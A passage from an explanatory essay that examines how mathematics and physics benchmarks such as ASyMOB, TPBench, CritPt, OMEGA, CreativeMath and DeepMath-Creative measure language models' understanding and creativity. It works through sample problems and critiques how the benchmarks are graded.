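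Some of the drop may come from faulty rewriting. In the rewritten problem, the drones must take fewer than 729 steps, whereas the original also allows 729. Recounting the triples with this change gives 422 instead of 735, so a model that solved the rewritten problem correctly would be marked wrong if the answer key still had 735. On a set of 30 problems, each such mistake would lower that model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

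### Errors of formulation and errors of solving

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that three models made on story versions of problems the models had solved in their original form. About 80% were formulation errors, in which the model set up the wrong mathematical problem, and most of the rest were errors of logic or calculation. In one story, the time a gear takes to turn once "must not exceed six rotations per minute". DeepSeek-R1 missed the intended meaning, which is that each turn takes at least 10 seconds. But the sentence is badly worded, because a time cannot be compared with a number of rotations per minute. The model had to work out what the sentence meant before doing any mathematics.

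In a separate experiment, models wrote down the mathematical problem behind each story without solving it, and o1-mini checked their version against the original. GPT-5 got 81.4% of these formulations right on average. When its formulation was right, it solved the story 82.7% of the time, so formulation errors don't explain all of its failures. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model must formulate the problem correctly to succeed.

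Their own figures for the 2025 stories show a looser connection between formulating a problem correctly and solving it. GPT-5 formulated 73.3% of the stories correctly and solved 79.2% of those, or 58.1% of all the stories. Its overall score was also 73.3%, so it solved another 15.2% despite a wrong formulation, which is 57% of the stories it formulated wrongly. GPT-5 clearly did better when its formulation was right, 79% against 57%, but it often found the right answer when its formulation was wrong. It may have understood the story better while solving it than when asked for a summary, and o1-mini may have rejected some good formulations.

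Training on problems rewritten as stories also helps. Cao and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 ordinary problems and another on 50,000 problems rewritten as stories. The first copy solved 39.0% of the plain 2024 stories and the second solved 46.4%. The second copy may have become better at identifying which mathematics applies, or it may only have adapted to stories that a language model had written around competition problems. In either case, once it has recovered the equations, what remains is the original problem, which it may be able to solve by a method it has practised.

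### Recalling an example or finding one

Textbook examples make it hard to tell understanding from recall. Many calculus courses use |x| to show that a continuous function need not be differentiable, and a model can repeat the example with its standard explanation. Asking for more explanation does not help much, because textbooks contain that too. A better test uses statements for which nobody has published a counterexample.

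*Learning to Disprove* shows how to produce such problems in bulk. It drops conditions from about 320,000 theorems that already had Lean proofs, which gives about 575,000 candidate statements. Not all of these are false, because a condition used in one proof may be unnecessary in another, but a verified counterexample proves that a statement is. The paper uses the statements mainly for training, and many will still resemble familiar ones, but the same method could supply new test problems.

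Open conjectures are another source of test problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 conjectures from recent papers, then passed the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples, most of which passed a check by another copy of the same model. About 60% of those from the first two rounds were labelled "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Five of the six from GPT-6 Astra Pro were labelled as needing a less obvious change to known objects. Models also assigned these labels, and no experts verified the mathematics.

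A counterexample can be evidence of understanding even if it is a well-known object. Mathematicians themselves keep lists of standard examples to use as counterexamples. If nobody has refuted the conjecture before, the model can recall the object, but it has to work out for itself which object meets the conjecture's conditions and prove that the conclusion fails.

Many of the counterexamples in the first two rounds, however, seemed to depend on an imprecise statement of the conjecture. One was a graph with a single point, which the model called a "literal counterexample". The models had been prompted to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Theoretical understanding includes noticing that a condition is missing, but also knowing which conditions people in the field take for granted. Lean can confirm that a counterexample refutes the statement as written, but judging whether it refutes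 the intended conjecture requires someone who knows the subject.

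## Tests of symbolic derivation in algebra and physics

Researchers test symbolic derivation by asking models for a general formula instead of a number. ASyMOB does this with university-level calculus, while TPBench and CritPt describe a physical system and ask for a result about it. All three date from 2025, and that year's models failed many of the harder problems. A correct formula does not prove that the model derived it. Formulas are also harder to mark automatically than numbers, and some of the low scores in physics turned out to be marking errors.

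### What a number can hide

One ASyMOB problem asks for the integral

∫₁² eˣ(x − 1) / (x(x + eˣ)) dx,

which is the area under a curve between x = 1 and x = 2. A short program can cut the area into thin strips, add them up and get 0.233 without any calculus. A solver who works symbolically has to notice that the expression is the derivative of ln(1 + eˣ/x). The area is then

ln(1 + e²/2) − ln(1 + e) = ln((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)),

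which is also about 0.233. If the question asked for a decimal, final-answer scoring would give both solvers full marks.

Adding letters to the problem rules out the strips:

∫₁² Aeˣ(x − 1) / (x(Beˣ + Gx)) dx = (A/B) ln((Be² + 2G)/(2(Be + G))).

A program cannot add up areas when A, B and G have no values, but computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and the free SymPy can still manipulate the symbols. Asking for a formula therefore prevents estimation but not the use of software.

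### Checking whether two formulas are equal

Two correct formulas can look completely different. For one ASyMOB problem the reference answer is ½√x, but Mathematica gives e^(½(ln x − 2 ln 2)). Splitting the exponent shows that they are equal:

e^(½ ln x) × e^(−ln 2) = √x × ½.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) checks answers automatically in two ways. In one, SymPy subtracts the reference answer from the model's answer and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This can reject a correct answer if SymPy fails to find the simplification. The benchmark contains five complicated expressions that always equal 1, and SymPy fails to recognise two of them. The check can also accept a wrong answer if the simplification relies on a false assumption. For example, replacing √(x²) with x assumes that x is not negative, so it gives the wrong value when x is −3.

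The other check puts random numbers into both formulas and compares the results. If they agree to within 0.002% five times in a row, the answers count as equal. A wrong formula can pass if it is close to the right one at the chosen points. For instance, √(x² + 1) and x differ by less than 0.002% once x is above about 158. A correct formula can also fail because of the limits of computer arithmetic. One altered problem has the answer e^(838310/4), which has about 91,000 digits, while ordinary computer arithmetic overflows at about 309 digits.

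Some integrals have many correct answers that differ only by a constant, so the checks accept a constant difference for these problems. For example, ½ sin²x and −½ cos²x are both integrals of sin x cos x, and they differ by ½.

A program also has to convert the model's typeset answer into a SymPy expression before either check can run. The program failed to convert about 9% of answers, so a small language model converted those. The small model did not grade any answers, but a mistake in its conversion could still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

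### One hundred problems and 35,368 versions

ASyMOB starts from 100 problems with no story or diagram: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a broad family of functions defined by series. Shalyt and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, took 55 from university-level benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45. They then altered the problems in ways meant to leave the solution method unchanged.

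One original problem asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). Adding symbolic constants changes the answer to Ae^(C/4), and replacing them with numbers changes it to, for example, 17e^(57/4). A third kind of alteration multiplies parts of the problem by a disguised 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), so the answer is still e^(1/4). Similar clutter often appears in the middle of a long derivation, even though these problems look artificial.

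Average accuracy fell from 74.6% on the originals to 46.8% on the whole benchmark. The table gives percentage scores for some of the systems. The last column also includes 10,000 extra versions with random two- or three-digit numbers.

| System | Originals | Letters added | Numbers added | Disguised 1s | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| o4-mini with code | 92 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 78.6 | 76.1 |
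| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 87 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o with code | 76 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 15.1 | 35.3 |
| SymPy alone | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

Shalyt and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns, and compare them to the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues on grade-school problems. But SymPy's score also fell, by 61 points, though it has no training data to memorise. The researchers had validated the original problems with algebra software, which gave SymPy an advantage on them. Still, its result shows that the altered problems are harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

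The overall average also depends on how many versions each problem has. Disguised 1s make up 55% of the benchmark, so they affect it the most. Because the researchers used every combination of the added letters, a problem with five letters has 31 lettered versions, while a problem with two has 3. If the problems with more letters were harder to begin with, the average would fall even if the alterations had no effect.

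Some individual results are harder to explain away. Replacing every added letter with the number 1 left the problem mathematically the same as the original, yet accuracy fell by half or more in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did slightly worse with numbers than with letters, even though a solver who can handle the letters could replace each number with a letter, solve the problem and put the numbers back.

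The three strongest models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, each kept more than 80% of their original accuracy and scored about 20 points above the next-best model. A system that only recited memorised answers could not do this. A DeepSeek model trained specifically to write formal proofs scored 46.3%, barely above the 45.4% of the general model it was built on, so the skill at formal proof that this training gave did not carry over to calculus.

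### Models, algebra software and both together

Letting models run code more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark, but did not help o4-mini and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9 points. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that SymPy also can't directly solve most of the problems that the strongest models fail, in which case a model gains nothing by handing SymPy the whole problem.

Algebra software can also give wrong answers. WolframAlpha, an online system from the makers of Mathematica, did so on the symbolic version of the limit above. Some models solved problems that the algebra systems could not.

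In one case, GPT-4o and the algebra system Mathematica together solved an integral that neither could solve alone. GPT-4o considered a useful substitution but got the answer wrong, and Mathematica failed on the original expression. The researchers had to tell GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution before using software, and Mathematica could then solve the simplified integral.

### From a physical system to a formula

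Physics problems, unlike those in ASyMOB, require the solver to first work out which expression describes the system. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that physicists mostly calculate directly and rely on approximations without stating exactly when they are valid, whereas mathematicians aim for exact statements with precise conditions.

TPBench has 57 problems, written or collected mainly by physicists and computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They come from unpublished research, private course material and a few very recent papers. There are five levels:

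- Levels 1 and 2, with 21 problems, are for undergraduates.
- Levels 3 and 4, with 25 problems, are for graduate students, and the hardest of these are close to easy research.
- Level 5, with 11 problems, is research. Each problem could be a difficult step in a published paper, but not a whole paper.

A level-1 problem concerns the radiation of a black body, an object that absorbs all light, in a space with d dimensions. The energy of such radiation depends on the temperature T in a way that a solver can derive quickly. The number of waves with frequency f grows as f^(d−1), and each carries an energy of f times some function g(f/T). The total energy is therefore proportional to

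∫ f^d g(f/T) df.

Substituting f = Ty takes a factor of T^(d+1) outside the integral, and the remaining integral is a constant. In three dimensions, this gives the T⁴ law.

TPBench requires answers to be written as Python functions. A program runs the model's function and the correct one and compares their outputs, which works for complicated formulas and answers with several parts. This method is a version of the random-number check and has the same weaknesses. A function can also return correct values by calculating them numerically, without containing a general formula.

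Models improved rapidly on TPBench even before it was published in February 2025. GPT-4o could solve almost no problems beyond undergraduate level. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eight months after GPT-4o, solved about half of the level-4 problems and a few at level 5. Many errors were algebra mistakes that made later steps wrong, but prompting a model to check its algebra in Python barely improved the results.

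### CritPt's research challenges

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 physics challenges, divided into 190 smaller tasks called checkpoints. More than 50 physicists wrote them from their own research, and each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work. The physicists compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a new graduate student. They kept the answers to 70 of the challenges private and avoided answers like 0, ½ and π, which are easy to guess because they occur often in physics.

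A checkpoint in the public example concerns four qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A circuit links them into two pairs, using one two-qubit gate for each pair. Each gate causes an error with probability p, and the 15 possible types of error are equally likely. The task is to find the fidelity of the final state, which here is the chance that the errors leave it unchanged.

A solver might assume that every error does damage, which gives (1 − p)². But 3 of the 15 errors act on both qubits of a linked pair in a way that cancels out. Only 12 do damage, so each pair survives with probability 1 − 12p/15 and the answer is

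F = (1 − 12p/15)².

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.85, while the careless formula gives 0.81.

The full challenge uses five gates and discards runs in which the circuit detects an error. Its answer is a ratio of two polynomials of degree five. Each gate can have no error or one of 15 possible errors, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. A program can go through them all, but someone working by hand needs a shortcut. GPT-5 solved the challenge in none of five attempts without tools and in four of five when it could run code.

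CritPt's marking program accepts numbers within a tolerance set by the physicists, checks formulas with SymPy and runs Python functions on test cases. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be correct.

### Low scores and an expert audit

GPT-5 had the best first results on CritPt, solving 5.7% of the challenges without tools, 10.6% with code, and 12.6% with code and web search. No other model solved more than 2%. On the checkpoints, GPT-5 scored between 15% and 21%, depending on its tools. Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models were far from solving research problems at the level of a junior researcher.

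The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has since run newer models on the same challenges. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 now tops the company's *CritPt Benchmark* page with 35.7%, which suggests that the best models of late 2026 still fail almost two-thirds of the challenges.

An audit by physicists casts serious doubt on that conclusion. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, review six physics benchmarks. They had no access to CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own for 56 of the challenges, repairing flawed questions and dropping two they could not repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the remaining 54, compared with 32.3% in Artificial Analysis's earlier test.

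Faulty questions explain little of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original wording. The auditors did not review the other 14, which may be harder, but even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set of 70, twice the official figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Some of it may come from tools, since Artificial Analysis ran the models without a harness. The audit also used a language model to compare final answers, and such a judge can be too lenient.

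The audit found clearer errors in other benchmarks. *PHYBench* scores a formula by how much editing it would need to match the reference answer, which is meant to give partial credit. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth, of weight P, rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grading program gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answer a zero.

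Across PHYBench and two other benchmarks drawn from public material, the auditors attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. But they looked only at questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers the grading program had rejected but not wrong answers it had accepted.

GSM8K scores led some readers to overestimate what models could do, while CritPt scores seem to have led some to underestimate it. *Is Physics Dead?*, an essay by Sous (2026), who co-authored the study, notes that the low scores seemed plausible because calculation is only part of a physicist's work. A revised version of CritPt has since been released, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists a hard subset of 40 CritPt challenges as part of the company's main index.

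A newer set of problems supports the auditors' view of what models can do. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and colleagues asked other physicists for unpublished results. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of these problems in preliminary tests in September. The finished benchmark, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), has 50 problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right for less than $3 a problem, according to the summary quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

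### Marking the formula, not the derivation

These scores all depend mainly on the final result. Graders of olympiad proofs read the whole argument, but the programs that mark ASyMOB and CritPt do not check the steps. TPBench adds a separate grade from a language model that reads the full solution but may miss errors. Ni and colleagues list the lack of "process credibility" tests among the main problems of language-model benchmarks.

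A complicated formula is much harder to guess than a number, but a solver can sometimes reconstruct it from numbers. Take the checkpoint with two gates. Anyone who knows that the answer is a quadratic in p can simulate the circuit at three values of p. The results are 1 at p = 0, 0.36 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 1. Only one quadratic fits all three:

1 − 1.6p + 0.64p² = (1 − 12p/15)².

Fitting a formula this way earns full marks even if the solver never notices that three of the errors cancel out. The method is legitimate, and physicists use it, but it is weak evidence of theoretical understanding. A solver who only fitted the formula might not know how to change it for a gate with different errors.

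TPBench and CritPt also don't test an earlier part of the work, deciding what to calculate, because they state the system and the quantity to find. Sous gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained a puzzling effect in the flow of electrons. A direct calculation would have involved too many interacting particles for any computer, so Laughlin guessed a formula with the right symmetry. He won a Nobel Prize for it. Chung and colleagues similarly say of their level-5 problems that much of a physicist's skill lies in choosing a question and arranging the steps to answer it.

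### Is it cheating to use tools?

If a model gives an integral to Mathematica and copies out the result, Mathematica did the derivation. On this view, a test of derivation should forbid software, and Huang and colleagues did forbid code in MATH-Perturb. For this reason, Shalyt and colleagues tested several models with and without software. Chung and colleagues avoided problems in which a person would need a calculator.

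Others reply that physicists use such software every day, so a test without it measures a skill that nobody needs in isolation. Zhu and colleagues take a middle position, treating numerical tools as a normal part of modern physics but web search as a shortcut. They designed their problems so that searching would not reveal the answer. GPT-5's score rose only from 10.6% to 12.6% with search, which suggests that they largely succeeded.

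Both views are reasonable because they concern different abilities. A score without tools is better evidence that the model itself can derive a result, while a score with tools is a better guide to whether a physicist could use the model. Comparing the two kinds of score causes problems. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a harness for physics problems, raised the CritPt score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 from 8% to 21.4%. The model was the same in both tests, so the increase came from better organisation of the work rather than from an improvement in the model's own ability at physics.

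The type of tool also matters, because a search engine may supply the whole answer, whereas code that checks a step or carries out a long expansion still leaves the model to plan the derivation. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval while able to search the literature and run code. The problems were unpublished, so it probably could not look up the answers, but it may have found useful methods.

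## Tests of creative insight

Problems in TPBench and CritPt state what to calculate, and known methods are often enough to solve them. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 try to test creative insight. OMEGA trains a model on one method and then tests it on problems meant to require another. CreativeMath shows a model known solutions to a problem and requires a different one. DeepMath-Creative tests whether a model can construct mathematical objects with unusual properties. The results are often cited as evidence that language models only recombine what they have memorised. None of the three can establish this, partly because some of their problems need no new idea and people also create by recombining.

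### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The most widely used typology comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. "Novel" can mean new to the person who has the idea, which Boden calls P-creative (for psychological), or new in history, which she calls H-creative. A pupil who thinks of the dot picture for odd numbers without having seen it is P-creative, however old the picture is. Boden considers P-creativity the more basic notion, but it is hard to establish for a language model whose training data may include the idea.

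Boden distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking to find out what its rules allow.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule.

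Boden considers most work by professional scientists and artists exploratory. The line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change makes something new possible.

### How OMEGA adapts them

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) turns this typology into three kinds of generalisation, meaning success on problems unlike those in training. It uses 40 problem generators, programs that fill a template with numbers and compute the answer. Exploratory problems are harder instances of a practised type. Compositional problems combine two skills the model practised separately. Transformative problems look like the practised ones, but the practised method is supposed to fail or become impractically long.

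A training problem for the exploratory kind asks for the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller and repeats with the remainder:

- 21,385 = 7 × 2,961 + 658
- 2,961 = 4 × 658 + 329
- 658 = 2 × 329

The answer is 329. The test problems use numbers of 15 to 20 digits, so the same method takes many more steps.

For the compositional kind, the model practises these divisors and also practises solving equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, whose solutions are 3, 5 and −4/9. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factor as

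x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1. A solver who only looks for real solutions will miss it, because x² + 1 is never zero for a real x.

The transformative kind starts from the same cubic equations. A solver can list every fraction that could be a solution, using the first and last coefficients, and try them all. The test problem is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

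The only possible rational roots of x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. But if x = t − 2/t, the first three terms become t⁵ − 32/t⁵. Writing u for t⁵ gives u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u is 8 or −4, and both give x ≈ 0.196. Nothing in the problem suggests this substitution, so a solver who invents it shows creative insight. However, the substitution goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, and a model may have learned it in training.

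Other transformative problems can be solved the ordinary way. In one, the solver must count the paths across a 10-by-10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall fills all but the top cell of the third column. The intended insight is that the only choice is where to leave the first column, so there are 10 paths. The solver can also use the same method as for any other grid, writing in each cell the number of ways to reach it, and get 10 after about a hundred easy additions.

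The match with Boden's typology is also loose. Running Euclid's method on longer numbers is procedural competence, and switching to a different known method does not change any rule of mathematics. Sun and colleagues even use the same problem, counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure, to illustrate both the exploratory and the compositional kind.

### Accuracy as the problems grow

Sun and colleagues first gave four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) 100 problems at each level of complexity. Accuracy fell from near the maximum towards zero as complexity increased. On the hardest problems about distributing letters among boxes, the models failed even with 32 attempts, although a short program can solve one of these problems using only 36 intermediate results. The researchers estimated that writing out the calculation would take about 21,000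 tokens (word fragments), well within the models' limits.

A solver who knows the method can still get a long calculation wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step solution succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step solution less than 1% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that such slips are only part of the explanation. They examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on one type of problem, finding the rank of a matrix. The share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the seventh, while the share spent on guesses about the answer grew. The calculations it did write out were more accurate at the harder levels. This weakness is a failure to carry out a known method, so it is weak evidence about creativity.

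### Practising one method

The main experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward was mainly for correct answers. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems at a time. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kind | Practised problems | Change on practised kind | Change on new problems |
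|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional | Rotating polygons; matching patterns | about +70; +16 | +15 |
| Transformative | Rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

Exploratory gains were usually clear but uneven. On greatest common divisor problems, practice at the two easiest levels raised accuracy at the third level only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even after practice at the first four.

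The best result in the table was the compositional one, where accuracy rose from 5% to 20%. Most other combinations improved by no more than about 6 points, and polynomial divisors did not improve at all. Each test set has only 20 to 50 problems, so a 6-point gain means one to three more problems solved.

On the transformative problems, accuracy after training was often 0%. The largest gain was 10 points, and the researchers found that it came from the old method succeeding on easy cases. When the model had to find the rank of matrices with 1s and 0s in a chequerboard pattern, accuracy fell from 70% before training to about 40% afterwards. The rank is the number of independent rows, and a chequerboard has only two different rows, so its rank is 2. Sun and colleagues suggest that training made the model more attached to the method it had practised. But that method, subtracting rows from one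 another, works very quickly on a chequerboard, so its use alone does not explain the drop.

These experiments show that practising one method does not teach a small model another. This is not very surprising, since the training did not reward the other method. Students who spent a week testing fractions as solutions to cubic equations would also be unlikely to invent de Moivre's substitution.

These results are weaker evidence about large models, which Sun and colleagues did not train. Even with the small model, the researchers controlled only the last stage of training. Qwen's developers had trained it on a lot of text, which may have included polynomial divisors and other combinations of the skills that the study treated as separate. The leading models, tested without further training, did badly on some transformative problems, especially those about where unusual curves cross, but their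 results varied a lot by problem type.

### Later experiments with the same three kinds

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by the same first author, moved the test to programming. It used a family of puzzles that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained the model by first rewarding programs that passed some of the checks, then only programs that passed all of them. Accuracy barely changed for hundreds of training steps, then rose quickly to 100%. Training can therefore give a model a method that it could not find by itself, although the same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles.

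The follow-up also repeated the three-way comparison on programs that simulate bouncing balls. Accuracy on problems that combined separately practised skills rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%, a far better result than in OMEGA. The researchers think this is because parts of a program can simply be joined together, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new plan. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero.

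In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) got a different result on OMEGA's transformative problems. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, only on logic puzzles. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 31 of 100 transformative problems before this training and 43 after learning to imitate worked puzzle solutions. This is weak evidence of a real gain, because the standard error of each score is about 5 points and 32 attempts give the model more chances to succeed by luck. Every version of the model failed on the same 34 problems, including those that need de Moivre's substitution, and the researchers judged only 24 of the 100 useful for comparing stages of training.

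On hard olympiad-style problems, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon a failed approach 80% less often. An extra reward for correct but unusual solutions partly reversed both changes. It also raised the share of these problems solved within 32 attempts from 29% to 36%, although a difference of 7 problems out of 100 could be chance. The poor results on OMEGA's transformative tests may therefore partly reflect the kind of training, and not just a limit of the model.

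Developers now also use OMEGA as an ordinary benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists overall scores from 38.9% to 53.4% for open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, but an overall score hides differences between the three kinds of problem. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two copies of OLMo 3 on 500 compositional and transformative problems. The copy trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% within 64 attempts, and the copy trained on similar ones solved 39.4%. But both copies had also been trained on other problems of these kinds, so the test no longer measures how well a model solves kinds of problem it was not trained on.

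### Asking for a different solution

CreativeMath is a more direct test. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, built it from 6,469 competition problems and 14,223 solutions on the website Art of Problem Solving. They tested models on 400 of the problems, ranging from a contest for younger pupils to the IMO. In each prompt, they gave the model a problem with one or more of its known solutions and asked for a new one.

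Three models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the solutions. A solution counted as correct if all three accepted it, and as novel if at least two judged it novel. The novelty could be a different method, different intermediate steps, different assumptions, greater generality, or a large difference in complexity. The table gives percentages for 5 of the 10 models, with their MATH scores for comparison.

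| Model | Correct | Correct and novel | Novel share of correct solutions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9 | 66.9 | 95.8 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8 | 48.8 | 82.9 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.8 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 30.1 | 49.5 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38.4 | 12.6 | 32.8 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o had the best MATH score but repeated a known approach in half of its correct solutions, so CreativeMath measures something that MATH does not. It is less clear that this is creativity. The top scorer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also one of the judges. Making a solution much longer could count as novelty, although Boden requires a creative idea to be valuable as well as new. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden had expected evaluating ideas to be harder for programs than generating them.

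The correctness check is a more serious problem. The judges were told to check whether the new solution led to the same result as the known ones. This is close to final-answer scoring, and the model had already seen that result. On USAMO problems, the ten models averaged 35% correct. When human experts graded the 2025 USAMO, most of the newer reasoning models scored below 5%. A model given a valid solution should do better than one that starts from nothing, but 35% still looks too high to be the share of valid proofs.

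This also casts doubt on the finding that the novel share of correct solutions rose from 55% in the easiest contest to 83% in the USAMO. Ye and colleagues suggest that hard problems push models towards creative solutions, but faulty proofs marked as correct would also raise the novel share, because they rarely resemble valid ones.

### Novel compared with what?

Ye and colleagues also compared each novel solution with every solution on their list, including any the model had not seen. About 95% were still different, which they take as a sign that models can go beyond existing human knowledge. But the list has only 605 solutions for the 400 problems. For 246 problems it has just one, which the model had already seen, so the second comparison could not change the result.

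If a test judges novelty by comparing a model's solution with a short list of known ones, it can count a well-known solution as novel. Suppose the problem is to add the first n odd numbers, and the only listed solution is algebraic. A model that instead arranges dots in a square gets credit for a novel solution, although that method is ancient. A longer list would prevent this mistake, but no list contains everything a model has read.

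### Asking for a construction

*DeepMath-Creative* (2025), by a team based mainly at Tongji University, contains 179 undergraduate and master's-level problems in which the solver must prove or refute a claim by constructing an example. Mathematicians marked the answers by hand, without model judges or novelty lists. An attempt in the wrong direction, such as trying to prove a false claim, scored 0. A flawed attempt in the right direction scored 0.5, and a valid one scored 1.

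OpenAI's o3-mini earned full marks on 133 problems (74%, although the text gives about 70%), DeepSeek-R1 on 128, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 114, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 99 and Alibaba's QwQ on 93. The marking was lenient about small gaps. Some failures were obvious, such as DeepSeek-R1's claim that a set of four points and a set of nine points had exactly the same shape.

One problem asks whether a function can have a definite slope at exactly five points. QwQ wrote at length without reaching an answer. One solution is the function

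f(x) = (x − 1)²(x − 2)²(x − 3)²(x − 4)²(x − 5)² if x is a fraction of whole numbers, and f(x) = 0 if it is not.

Every interval, however small, contains numbers of both types, so around any point other than 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the function keeps jumping between 0 and a positive value and has no slope there. Near 1, the function lies between 0 and a multiple of (x − 1)², so its slope at 1 is zero. The same reasoning applies at the other four points.

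The DeepMath-Creative paper concludes that the models' successes probably come from recombining memorised patterns, not from genuine creativity. Its evidence is that models did best on undergraduate problems, did worse on harder ones and offered no useful strategy for open problems. Mathematics students would show the same pattern. Boden uses AI pioneer Seymour Papert's phrase "superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of dismissing an AI system because it falls short of the heights of human intelligence.

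### Recombination or insight?

The function with a slope at exactly five points is a good test of that conclusion, because it is plainly a recombination. Textbooks contain a function that equals x² for rational numbers and 0 for irrational numbers, and it has a slope only at 0. The solution replaces x² with the square of a polynomial that is zero at five points. A student who knew both ingredients but had never seen them combined would deserve credit for the idea, which Boden's typology classes as combinational creativity. The DeepMath-Creative paper quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that to create is to choose the few useful combinations among countless useless ones.

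So recombination can involve insight. It is more useful to distinguish recalling a whole solution from putting one together, but a mark of 1 does not show which happened. The same doubt arises as with CounterMATH, because the team wrote its problems with reference to textbooks.

Many human solutions would fail the stricter tests. Ye and colleagues note that later solutions on Art of Problem Solving often modify earlier ones. In one of their examples, the second solution differs only slightly from the first, and their judges might well have rejected it as not novel. If creativity required techniques that the solver had never seen, hardly any olympiad proof would qualify, because contestants train on standard techniques for years.

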